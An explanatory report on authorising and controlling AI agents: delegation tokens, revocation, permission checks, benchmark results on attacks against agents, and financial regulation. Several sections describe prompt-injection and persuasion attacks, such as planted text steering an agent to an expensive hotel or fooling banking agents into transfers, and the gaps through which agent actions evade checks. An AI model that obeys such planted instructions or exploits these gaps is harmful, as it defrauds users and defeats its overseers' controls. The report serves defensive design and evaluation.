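Here dᵢ is the information about decision i, and H(rᵢ₋₁) is the hash of the previous record. The logging system signs each record. If someone changes $4,800 to $480 in an old record, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

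A chain does not protect against someone who controls both the log and the signing key, because that person could rewrite every record from the altered one onwards. Someone could also delete the latest records without breaking the chain. The bank can guard against both by regularly sending the newest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. A rewritten or shortened log would then not match the hash the auditor holds.

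He and Yu call for one complete record of every proposal, including those the system rejects. The record would contain the request, the context, the policy version, the evaluators' opinions, the authority issued and the outcome. An auditor could then reconstruct why the agent had authority at a particular moment, even if the policy has since changed. The design assumes that the evidence store has not been compromised.

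The log should not contain working permissions, since anyone who can read it might use them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid logging a complete transaction token. A service may log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. The contents may still include personal information, such as the address of the computer that sent the request, so the organisation also has to restrict access to the log.

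## What may an agent pass on to another agent?

Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer asks an AI agent to reorder surgical gloves, and the agent delegates the price comparison to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs only some of the officer's permissions. The hospital has to limit the permissions each agent receives, and its systems must distinguish between the officer and the two agents.

### Impersonation and delegation

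The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use the officer's login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation because the systems the agent contacts can't distinguish it from the officer. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and those systems can see that it is acting for the officer.

Agents often impersonate people by using their logins. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that private equity firms let agents research acquisitions through partners' logins, and that insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute the agents' actions to those people.

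A borrowed login can also hide what an agent cannot do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal as a physician. One patient's record includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video. The physician overlooks its warning that it did not use all the information. A portal that recognised the agent could have prompted a person to watch the video.

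Their paper, from January 2025, proposes three tokens:

- **User ID token.** This identifies the person and comes from an ordinary login service.
- **Agent ID token.** This identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token.** The user signs this to authorise the agent. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and can specify what the agent may do and when its authority expires.

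OAuth token exchange records a similar relationship, but an authorisation server issues the token. The agent sends the server one token for the officer and one for itself, and receives a new token that names both. After a second exchange for the sub-agent, the token might include:

```
"sub": "purchasing-officer",
"act": {
  "sub": "price-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The price agent is now acting for the officer, and the purchasing agent acted before it. If an agent sends only the officer's token, the result is impersonation, so using the standard doesn't guarantee delegation.

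Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors named in a token as information only. If a token names a purchasing agent as an earlier actor, the server that receives it must not consider that agent when deciding whether to allow a request. The authorisation server therefore has to apply the purchasing agent's limits when it issues the token.

### The intersection rule

An agent acting for a person should be able to do only what the person may do, the agent may do and the task needs. For the purchasing agent and then the sub-agent, this gives:

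> E₁ = P ∩ G₁ ∩ N₁
>
> E₂ = E₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ N₂

P is the set of actions the officer may perform, G₁ and G₂ are the actions the two agents may perform, and N₁ and N₂ are the actions their tasks need. The symbol ∩ denotes the actions that sets have in common, and E₁ and E₂ are the agents' resulting permissions.

| | May do | Task needs | Resulting permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Read prices, read contracts, place orders, approve suppliers | | All four |
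| Purchasing agent | Read prices, read contracts, place orders, schedule deliveries | Read prices, place orders | Read prices, place orders |
| Sub-agent | Read prices, read contracts, search the web | Read prices, read contracts | Read prices |

The sub-agent needs to read the contracts to look for negotiated discounts. All three may normally read them, but the purchasing agent's task did not include contracts, so it cannot pass on permission to read them. The purchasing agent would have to request a wider grant.

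Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends the rule to cover prohibitions:

> S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each scope S lists permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, along with a set X of forbidden combinations of actions. An agent that delegates can only remove items from R, A and D. It can add prohibitions to X but not remove any, because everyone's prohibitions continue to apply.

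The rule is too strict for work that a program does on its own behalf. For example, it would have stopped Hardy's compiler from writing its statistics file. A program needs a separate permission for such work.

Someone or something also has to decide which permissions a task needs. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses a small language model to match the user's request to a limited list of permissions before any agent starts work, so text that an agent reads later can't add to the list. The model retrieved the right permissions for about 90 per cent of test requests, in under 20 milliseconds, and the rest would need correcting. South and colleagues would instead have a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules for the user to review. The review would catch some mistakes, but it would be tedious for a person who delegates dozens of tasks a day.

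### Restrictions that a holder can't remove

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorisation server each time it delegates. Macaroons and Biscuits are tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow ("attenuate") without contacting the server.

A macaroon contains a list of restrictions and a signature made with HMAC, a hash that also requires a secret key. For the glove order, the hospital's server creates the first signature, the purchasing agent adds a restriction to the hospital's catalogue, and then adds another that makes the sub-agent's access read-only:

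> s₀ = HMAC(secret, "request=123")
>
> s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "domain=catalogue")
>
> s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation=read")

Each signature is the key for the next one. The sub-agent receives the three pieces of text and s₂, but not s₁. If it deletes "operation=read", the shortened list needs s₁ as its signature, and the sub-agent can't compute s₁ from s₂. If it adds "operation=write", it gains nothing, because a request must satisfy every restriction on the list. The hospital's server has the original secret, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with s₂.

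Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a macaroon was 30 times faster than token exchange. But in their design, services still check each token with the central server before acting on it. The researchers also assume that everything runs on one network and that the agents' ordinary code, as opposed to their language models, is not malicious.

Checking a macaroon requires its secret, so anyone who can check one could also forge one. A Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures. Each block of restrictions contains the public key for checking the next block, and an agent that adds a block passes on only the newest private key. Any server with the issuer's public key can check the chain but can't create a new one. Biscuits are larger and slower to process than macaroons, so Veski and colleagues chose macaroons.

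### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds on Biscuits to create the Agent Identity Protocol. Its "invocation-bound capability tokens" combine the agents' identities, their permissions and a record of the work. In Prakash's example, the token grows in four steps:

1. A company gives its main agent every tool, a budget of 5 dollars and permission for up to three delegations.
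2. The main agent delegates searching and browsing to a research agent, with a budget of 50 cents.
3. The research agent delegates only searching to a temporary sub-agent, with a budget of 10 cents.
4. The sub-agent adds a hash of its result and reports that it spent 3 cents.

Each agent signs the block it adds to the token and must give a reason for delegating. A server rejects the token if any block widens the permissions in an earlier one. For a single request with no further delegation, the protocol uses a simpler signed token.

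Prakash measured the overhead on one laptop, with all the programs communicating locally. The simpler token added 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086 per cent. A real network would add delays, but the cryptography takes far less time than running a language model.

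The protocol also rejected all 600 attacks in a test that covered six kinds, including altered tokens and attempts to widen a permission. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but not excessive delegation or blank reasons, because they have no rules about either. The test shows that the software enforces its own rules, but not that those rules prevent harm. For example, an agent could meet the requirement to give a reason by writing "work".

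Each budget applies to only one token. The protocol does not add up spending across tokens, so an agent with a 5-dollar budget could give a 5-dollar budget to each of 20 sub-agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes tracking the credit itself so that only one agent can hold it at a time. A simpler solution is to have the payment server keep a running total of spending for the original task.

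### What existing standards cover

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, concluded that OAuth works well when agents work inside one organisation and their users are present. It found serious gaps in other cases, and most of them remain.

| Need | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Show who acts for whom | Token exchange | A consistent record across token types and organisations |
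| Narrow permissions at each step | Token exchange can issue a narrower token | A requirement that the new token be narrower |
| Cancel a whole chain | Token revocation and standard security alerts | An automatic link between a token and those exchanged for it |
| Work across organisations | OpenID Federation and draft OAuth extensions | Widespread use by agents |
| Prevent dangerous combinations | Nothing in OAuth | A check on earlier actions |
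| Act for several people | No widely used standard | A rule for whose permissions apply |

In April, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent record of actors, but it was one person's draft, not an adopted standard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that even the basic principles, such as recording the delegation chain and narrowing permissions at each step, are an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

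### Cancelling a grant while sub-agents are working

If the officer cancels the glove order after the purchasing agent has delegated parts of it, a sub-agent's token may outlast the token exchanged for it, as transaction tokens can. Offline tokens are even harder to cancel, because the issuer may not know they exist. South calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved".

One remedy is to make every permission depend on the one above it. Under the *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), revoking an agent's token invalidates all tokens that descend from it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat" credentials, which stop working unless the parent agent regularly proves it is still active. This limits how long an orphaned sub-agent can continue, but sub-agents will also stop if their parent merely crashes.

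Revocation takes time to spread. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a bank with ten agents and three levels of delegation, and some operations still got through while the revocation travelled down the chain. South suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential allows, so that an agent with three operations left can perform only three more, however late the revocation arrives.

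Cancelling everything below a revoked grant can also stop legitimate work. In an example from *VERA* (2026), a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise the same task agent. If the hospital revokes the billing agent's grant, the task agent should lose its billing permissions but keep its scheduling permissions. The hospital therefore has to record which grant supports each permission.

Even a perfect record can't recall an action already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a message or reservation may already have left the chain of agents. If the glove order is in the supplier's queue, the hospital has to cancel it with the supplier.

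The hospital may want to act before it is sure that anything is wrong. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. If the purchasing agent starts behaving strangely, the hospital could suspend its sub-agents' ordering without revoking their grants. Trouble in a sub-agent could also prompt a review of the purchasing agent's work.

### A sub-agent in another organisation

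If the hospital's agent delegates to a supplier's agent, the supplier can check a signature but must still decide whether the signer is authorised to act for the hospital. South gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login service covers all three. A draft OAuth extension would let the agent exchange a token from one organisation for a token issued by another, and the new token would still identify the original user.

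That exchange works only if the second organisation trusts the first. Companies often establish this trust by hand, using lists of approved partners and keys. The OpenID Foundation recommends its own OpenID Federation standard, in which a shared authority vouches for each organisation's keys and limits what each may issue. Systems should fail closed if they can't verify this chain of trust.

Prakash's protocol identifies long-lived agents by a web address, where a server can find a signed document containing the agent's public key. Prakash expects the signature to expose a forged document if an attacker takes over the address. But the attacker could also replace the key and sign the document with the new one, and only a server that already knew the old key would notice.

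Neither approach controls what the supplier's agent does with information after receiving it. The hospital should send only what the supplier needs, such as the size and quantity of gloves.

### Two permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose one agent is allowed to read patient records and another is allowed to email people outside the hospital. The first sends a patient's diagnosis to the second, which emails it to a stranger. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. The intersection rule doesn't prevent this because the agents shared data, not permissions. Prakash's protocol doesn't either, although its records may help investigators afterwards.

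Muruaga's solution keeps a history of actions for the whole chain of agents and compares each new request with a list of forbidden combinations. If the list forbids reading confidential records and sending outside email in the same session, the system refuses whichever action comes second.

Muruaga tested this by inserting harmful tool calls directly, so the result did not depend on the model resisting an attack. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100 per cent to zero. Performance on useful work also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. Any rule that considers only types of action is likely to cause some loss, since it would also block a harmless email to a supplier after the agent had read a confidential file.

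The guarantee applies only to listed combinations within one session. An agent that saved a diagnosis on Monday could email it in a new session on Tuesday. To prevent that, the hospital would have to label the saved file as confidential and check the label whenever an agent tried to send it.

### One agent acting for several people

South describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the finance chief can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the chat. The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when an agent serves a channel of twelve people, and notes that current frameworks have no way to express the answer.

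For information the agent posts, the safe rule is the intersection of what all the readers may see:

> E = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ P₁₂

This makes the agent less useful as the group grows, because adding one trainee could remove its access to most of the company's financial data. The agent could instead answer sensitive questions privately, using only the permissions of the person who asked.

Actions need a different rule. If a manager in the channel asks the agent to order laptops, the trainee's lack of purchasing authority shouldn't block the order. The agent should use the manager's permissions to place the order and the whole group's permissions for anything it posts about the order. It therefore needs reliable evidence of who made each request, which a shared login for the channel can't provide.

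## What misuse do these controls stop in tests, and what gets through?

A useful test has to count the legitimate tasks an agent completes as well as the attacks that succeed, because a permission system that refused every request would stop every attack.

### The Vault contest

Uchibeke's company runs Vault, a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A language model handles the conversation, and the Open Agent Passport checks each transfer the model requests. By March 2026 the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions, 2,419 of them refusals.

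Vault has five tiers with different policies. The easiest has high limits and lets the agent pay anyone. Attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts on that tier (74.6 per cent). The model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of attempts. The permission check refused only five, so the success rate measures how easily people persuaded the model.

In the contest's hardest tier, attackers made 879 attempts to win a $5,000 prize, and all failed. Some attackers in the contest convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and it wrote the tool call, but the check blocked it because the amount or the recipient broke the policy.

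It isn't clear what the strict policy allowed. The paper says in one place that the agent had zero capabilities and a zero-dollar limit, which would rule out every transfer, and in another that the policy permitted transfers to listed recipients within a limit. The contest's counts fit the second description better. The published algorithm checks capabilities before the amount or recipient, so every refusal for an agent with no capabilities should have been for "unknown capability". The strict tier produced 1,911 refusals, but the whole contest produced only 1,453 for that reason. Another 150 in the strict tier were for malformed requests, so at least 308 must have had some other reason, such as a forbidden recipient. This suggests that the agent had some capabilities, unless the software ran its checks in a different order.

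Under either description, the strict tier allowed no transfers, and the test had no users trying to make legitimate ones. Attackers could not persuade the check to allow a transfer, as expected of software that ignores the conversation, but this does not show that a policy loose enough for a working bank would be safe. The three middle tiers could provide more evidence on that, but the paper gives success rates only for the easiest and hardest tiers. By subtraction, the middle tiers account for 1,940 decisions, of which 1,437 allowed the request.

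The attackers also volunteered, chose their own tier and mostly relied on persuasion instead of attacking the software. They could not read the policy, whereas a dishonest employee might be able to. Uchibeke acknowledges most of these limits, but has a commercial interest in the result.

### How easily do financial agents give way?

Vault tested one banking agent. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 31 simulated financial settings, including loan approval, insurance claims and cross-border payments. The agents could change real records in the simulated databases, so the researchers could check what an attack had done instead of relying on the agent's account. The researchers built 107 weaknesses into the settings, based on real regulatory violations, and attacked each with eight techniques, making 856 attacks in total.

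On average, attacks succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50 per cent of the time against Qwen3-Max. These averages understate the danger, because a real attacker can try several techniques. At least one of the eight techniques worked on 26 per cent of the weaknesses for Haiku and 86 per cent for Qwen3-Max. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 21 per cent. All ten models tested are now at least one generation old, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

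Role-play and hypothetical scenarios generally worked better than disguising the request in code. Insurance was the easiest area to attack for several of the models, while lending was harder. The researchers suggest this is because lending follows explicit thresholds, whereas insurance staff have to interpret policies and consider urgent exceptions. If so, fixed rules may help least where models are easiest to fool, since a decision point can compare a loan with a credit limit but can't easily judge whether a claimant's emergency justifies an exception.

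FinVault shows why an agent that handles money needs an outside control. The defences it tested were other language models that looked for suspicious requests, so it does not measure how well default deny would work.

### Fixed rules in customer service

In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rules on agents with tasks to complete. Their system, PCAS, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Its rules can therefore depend on where information came from and who approved a step, as well as on the tool call itself.

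One test of PCAS used τ²-bench, a set of simulated conversations between customers and service agents. The agents must follow hundreds of lines of rules about bookings, cancellations, refunds and payments. In the February 2026 version of the paper, PCAS raised "policy compliance" from 48 to 93 per cent, with no violations while it was running. Since there were no violations, the remaining 7 per cent were probably runs in which the agent obeyed the rules but failed the customer's task for another reason, such as a planning mistake.

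A later revision renames the system FORGE, drops the 48 and 93 per cent figures and reports completed tasks instead. It covers all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with three models making four attempts at each. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63 to 77.5 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, from 82.5 to 81 per cent.

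Blocking actions can help an agent finish its work, because FORGE gives a reason for each refusal and the agent can correct itself. For example, if the agent tries to book a bag that the customer didn't ask for, it can make the booking again without the bag. FORGE blocked at least one action in 68 of the 600 airline attempts, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68.

The published rules for this test are mostly prohibitions, so it tests enforcement outside the model more than default deny. FORGE lets its operator decide what happens when no rule applies. The airline and the shop both require agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the researchers left this rule out of the FORGE policy. The airline agents made several calls at once in about 34 per cent of the turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of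 what is forbidden, which allow anything left off them.

Benchmark scores can also hide violations. Palumbo and colleagues audited the retail runs made without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent broke the shop's rules by looking up products before confirming the customer's identity. Thirteen of these received full marks, because the benchmark mainly checks whether the right orders are in the database at the end.

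A language model also translated the airline's rules into formal ones, five separate times. Each translation was revised until it agreed with the judgments that a second instance of the same model made about a set of recorded decisions. In later tests, two translations did as well as the handwritten policy, but another blocked a legitimate cancellation in all five attempts. The judge had labelled all three cancellations in the recorded decisions as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have agreed with it on all three. Vault's strict tier has the same problem because it contains nothing that the policy should allow.

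### The cost of stopping planted instructions

FORGE's results on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, show this trade-off more clearly. The agent used GPT-4o, and each defence was tested on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, repeated five times. In every row below except the first, the user's original request is repeated after the agent reads tool results, as a simple precaution.

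| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, checking each action's source | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, restricting all actions after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

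Under the last policy, FORGE refuses any action with significant consequences once an agent has read text from an untrusted source. This stops nearly all attacks but makes the agent almost useless for work that begins with reading an email.

The policy in the row above it checks whether the user requested this kind of action and whether its target came from a trusted source. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file without naming it, FORGE itself finds the largest file in the directory listing and compares it with the agent's choice. This distinguishes the file the user meant from others in the same listing, but someone has to write a rule for each way of choosing a target.

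Even with these finer rules, the agent completed 21 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than it did with the repeated request alone. In Muruaga's test on AgentDojo, blocking dangerous combinations of actions also reduced useful work, but by less. Letting a model pick the tools in advance lowers task completion by about ten points and lets through more than three times as many attacks as the finer FORGE policy. A company might accept this for an agent that schedules meetings, but probably not for one that makes payments.

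The 0.9 per cent figure overstates the harm done. In 33 of the 43 attacks it counts, the benchmark recorded a success because the agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions, even though FORGE blocked every attempt. Only 10 of the 4,745 attacks, or 0.2 per cent, achieved anything.

However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and someone who knew the policy would look for harmful actions it permits. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one would probably resist more attacks on its own and might complete more tasks.

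*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested C-Trace, a monitor that applies fixed rules, in four case studies, each with 400 attack dialogues and 50 ordinary ones. No attack succeeded, but the test assumes that C-Trace extracts the relevant facts exactly, which guarantees that it catches every violation. The absence of false alarms in the 200 ordinary dialogues is more informative, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

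### Can a language model make the decision?

A language model could act as the decision point and might cope better with requests that no rule anticipated. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, built such a system, which is separate from the similarly named Agent-ZTA. A central agent receives each access request and consults up to eight specialised ones, all supplied with the relevant policies:

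1. Core agents consider the requester's identity, its certificates and any known threats. If one of them refuses, the request fails immediately.
2. If none refuses, supporting agents examine matters such as data policy, compliance and recent activity, and each gives a trust score and a confidence score.
3. A formula combines the assessments and compares the result with the threshold for the part of the network that holds the resource.

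The system made the correct decision 95 per cent of the time, with a precision of 93.9 per cent and a recall of 96.3 per cent. If a "positive" result means permission, about 6 in every 100 requests the system allowed should have been refused. If it means refusal, the system let through about 4 in every 100 requests it should have stopped. Either rate might be tolerable for an internal document library, but not for a payment system that attackers can try repeatedly.

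Roy and colleagues reduce random variation by setting the models to choose the most likely word each time, so identical requests should get identical answers, but an attacker can still reword a request. They also argue that one compromised agent can't grant access alone, because approval requires agreement. This protection is weaker if the agents share a flaw, as they might if they all use the same model.

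Fixed rules are also faster. FORGE took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to reach a decision on its server with 32 agents running at once. A single call to a language model usually takes at least several hundred milliseconds, and Agentic-ZTA may need several calls for one request.

FinVault's results for guard models, which screen requests for signs of an attack, are much worse than Agentic-ZTA's:

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
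|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

Llama Guard 3 was more likely to flag an ordinary request than an attack. It is a general-purpose safety model, so comparing it with a system that looks up an organisation's own policies isn't quite fair. But the result shows that a model that can recognise harmful requests in general may not recognise them in finance.

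Some decisions nevertheless depend on what a message means. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that shares information with the manager of an employee named Alex. The manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting, and a fixed rule allows the question. The assistant's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with Alex's parents and stress about a failed client pitch. A language model flags the draft because it gives reasons for Alex's absences, and FORGE blocks it. The second draft gives only the times.

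In the same system, the assistant can't send project data to an outside client until a vice-president approves. A fixed rule checks for a recorded approval, so rewording the request doesn't help. It makes sense to use fixed rules for anything a system can look up, and to let a model add refusals where the decision depends on content. If the model can only refuse, an attacker who fools it still can't do anything the fixed rules forbid.

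### Misuse within a mandate

One AgentDojo attack succeeded because the agent had permission to do what the attacker wanted. A user asked the agent to book a hotel in Paris from 1 to 5 May, under a price ceiling. Planted text told it to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. The user had requested a booking, the hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the dates matched, but the FORGE policy had no rule about price. The policy allowed the booking in 3 of 4,745 attacks when the user's request was not also repeated to the agent.

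A rule about price would have stopped this booking, but an attacker might then steer the agent to a cheap hotel that the attacker owns. A company would hardly need an agent if the permission specified every detail, so any useful permission leaves the agent some choice. An attacker who can influence that choice can misuse the permission without breaking a rule. A low spending limit reduces the possible loss, and a person can review unusual bookings, but neither makes the agent's choices trustworthy.

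FORGE's airline rules have a similar gap. They require the customer's confirmation before an agent changes a booking, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere in the relevant conversation and don't tie it to a particular reservation. The rules could therefore treat a customer's agreement to one change as agreement to another. Tying each confirmation to an exact request would fix this.

An agent can also send harmful content through a channel it is allowed to use. Suppose a clinic lets an agent email patients about their appointments, and the agent tells one of them to stop taking a medicine. The sender, recipient and tool are all permitted. The Open Agent Passport would not catch this because it evaluates actions and not content, as Uchibeke acknowledges. A model that reads outgoing messages might catch it, but it could also miss something, and in Palumbo and colleagues' system a single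 missed medical detail would breach privacy.

### Permitted steps that add up

The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call separately, so it can allow many small transfers that together exceed a limit, even though none does alone. Bank regulators call a similar practice structuring. Uchibeke's draft of the next version keeps running totals for each agent. That would catch one agent splitting a payment, but not several agents making one small payment each, unless the bank also keeps a total for the account or the original task.

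FORGE can keep a running total of an agent's actions. In a test with a coding agent, it blocked further edits once the agent had changed more than 1,000 lines without running a security scan. A similar rule could total an agent's payments within a session. Daily limits are more awkward because FORGE's policy language has no built-in concept of time, so whoever writes the policy has to handle dates by hand.

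Money is relatively easy to count, but it is harder to tell when a series of permitted questions about a patient has revealed a diagnosis, or when several ordinary purchases amount to a project that nobody approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, names two main unsolved problems: limiting the combined effect of permitted actions, and enforcing permissions while an agent is running.

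### Actions that never reach the check

The ten AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against the finer FORGE policy, even with the repeated request, didn't involve a forbidden tool call. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and the agent did so in its final answer to the user. FORGE checks an agent's tool calls but, in this test, did not check what the agent wrote to the user. A bank's agent could do similar damage by telling a customer to send money to a fraudulent account. The customer would make the payment, so no check on the agent's payments would apply.

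Other actions get through because the system's designers did not connect them to the check. FORGE monitors the tool functions of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests. If a program communicates in another way, FORGE does not detect or block the communication. It can also miss part of an agent's history when a tool starts several tasks at once and FORGE has not yet recorded their messages. A rule about untrusted text could then allow an action because the text isn't in the record yet.

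FORGE's guarantee therefore holds only if every relevant action passes through the check and the recorded facts are accurate. An organisation can make the first condition more likely to hold by blocking all network connections except those that go through the check.

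## How are agents given permissions in finance?

Banks and brokers have let software move money for decades, and the law already requires some of them to refuse certain transactions automatically. These rules also apply to an AI agent's orders and payments, and they resemble the permission checks described so far.

### Two rules that work by refusal

The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) created the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on US exchanges, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must reject it if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is abnormal, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's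 trading program can't switch them off.

The credit and capital limits apply to the total of a customer's orders, so an agent can't evade them by splitting a large trade into small ones. But the rule is looser than default deny, because a foolish trade within the limits can go through.

A failure at the broker Knight Capital in 2012 showed why it matters where the check is placed. After a faulty software update, Knight's system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while filling 212 customer orders, and the company lost over 460 million dollars. The SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars under the rule, partly because it had no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, covered the rule in its 2026 oversight report.

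The European rule for online payments normally requires a bank to confirm that the customer is present by using two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. The bank must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must work only for that amount and payee. This is called dynamic linking, and it is a bound permission that millions of people already use. A customer can approve several payments at once with a code that covers their total and the named payees. Banks may skip the procedure for some payments, such as small ones and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted.

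The EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has required dynamic linking since September 2019. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on new payment laws in November 2025, so a bank designing an agent should also check the new text and its start dates.

The rule assumes that a person reads the screen before approving. If an agent can read the code on its owner's phone and enter it, the code is still tied to a specific amount and payee, but no person has looked at them. The UK has similar rules, and the law firm Pinsent Masons expects new ones on consent and authorisation for payments that agents make. According to Payment Expert (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March that it would consider whether payment regulation needs to change for agents. It is also unsettled who is liable when an agent pays the wrong person.

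### Binding duties in lending

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that a prompt injection can make a lender break this law even if nothing is stolen. If planted text changes an agent's assessment of an applicant, the lender may send a refusal letter that gives false reasons.

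The US consumer finance regulator published guidance in 2023 on how this duty applies to AI, then withdrew it in May 2025. The duty itself is in Regulation B, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The duty doesn't specify which permissions a lender should give an agent, but a lender that can't establish which agents, tools and data contributed to a decision will struggle to show that its stated reasons are true.

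The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The supplier must design the system to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop it. A bank that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee it, and keep the logs for at least six months.

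Guda and colleagues argue that a bank breaches these duties if its agent can reach tools that the instructions don't cover, even if the agent never uses them. This reading is reasonable, but the articles they quote refer to "appropriate technical and organizational measures" and do not mention tool permissions. No court can have settled the question, because the duties do not yet apply.

European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that this restriction can cover a credit score calculated by an outside company if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank can't avoid the restriction just by having one agent calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

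### What supervisors advise

Most official statements about agents in finance are advice, but a firm that ignores them may break an existing rule.

FINRA's 2026 report was the first of its annual reports to discuss AI agents. It warned that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA encourages firms to monitor which systems their agents can reach, decide where a person must be involved, track what the agents do and limit their behaviour. Guda and colleagues call these limits a FINRA mandate, which overstates their force. According to GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*, the document creates no new rules, though examiners will look at how firms manage AI. In IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer stressed that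 firms' existing duties to supervise their business apply whether a person or an agent does the work.

US bank regulators have said less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and tells banks to choose controls for them through their general risk management. The guidance also excludes fixed-rule software with no underlying statistical or economic theory, so it would not normally cover the permission check either. It would still cover a conventional credit-scoring model that an agent consults.

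Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. A bank can face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices, but not merely for departing from the guidance. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

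In the UK, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a firm should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company built the system.

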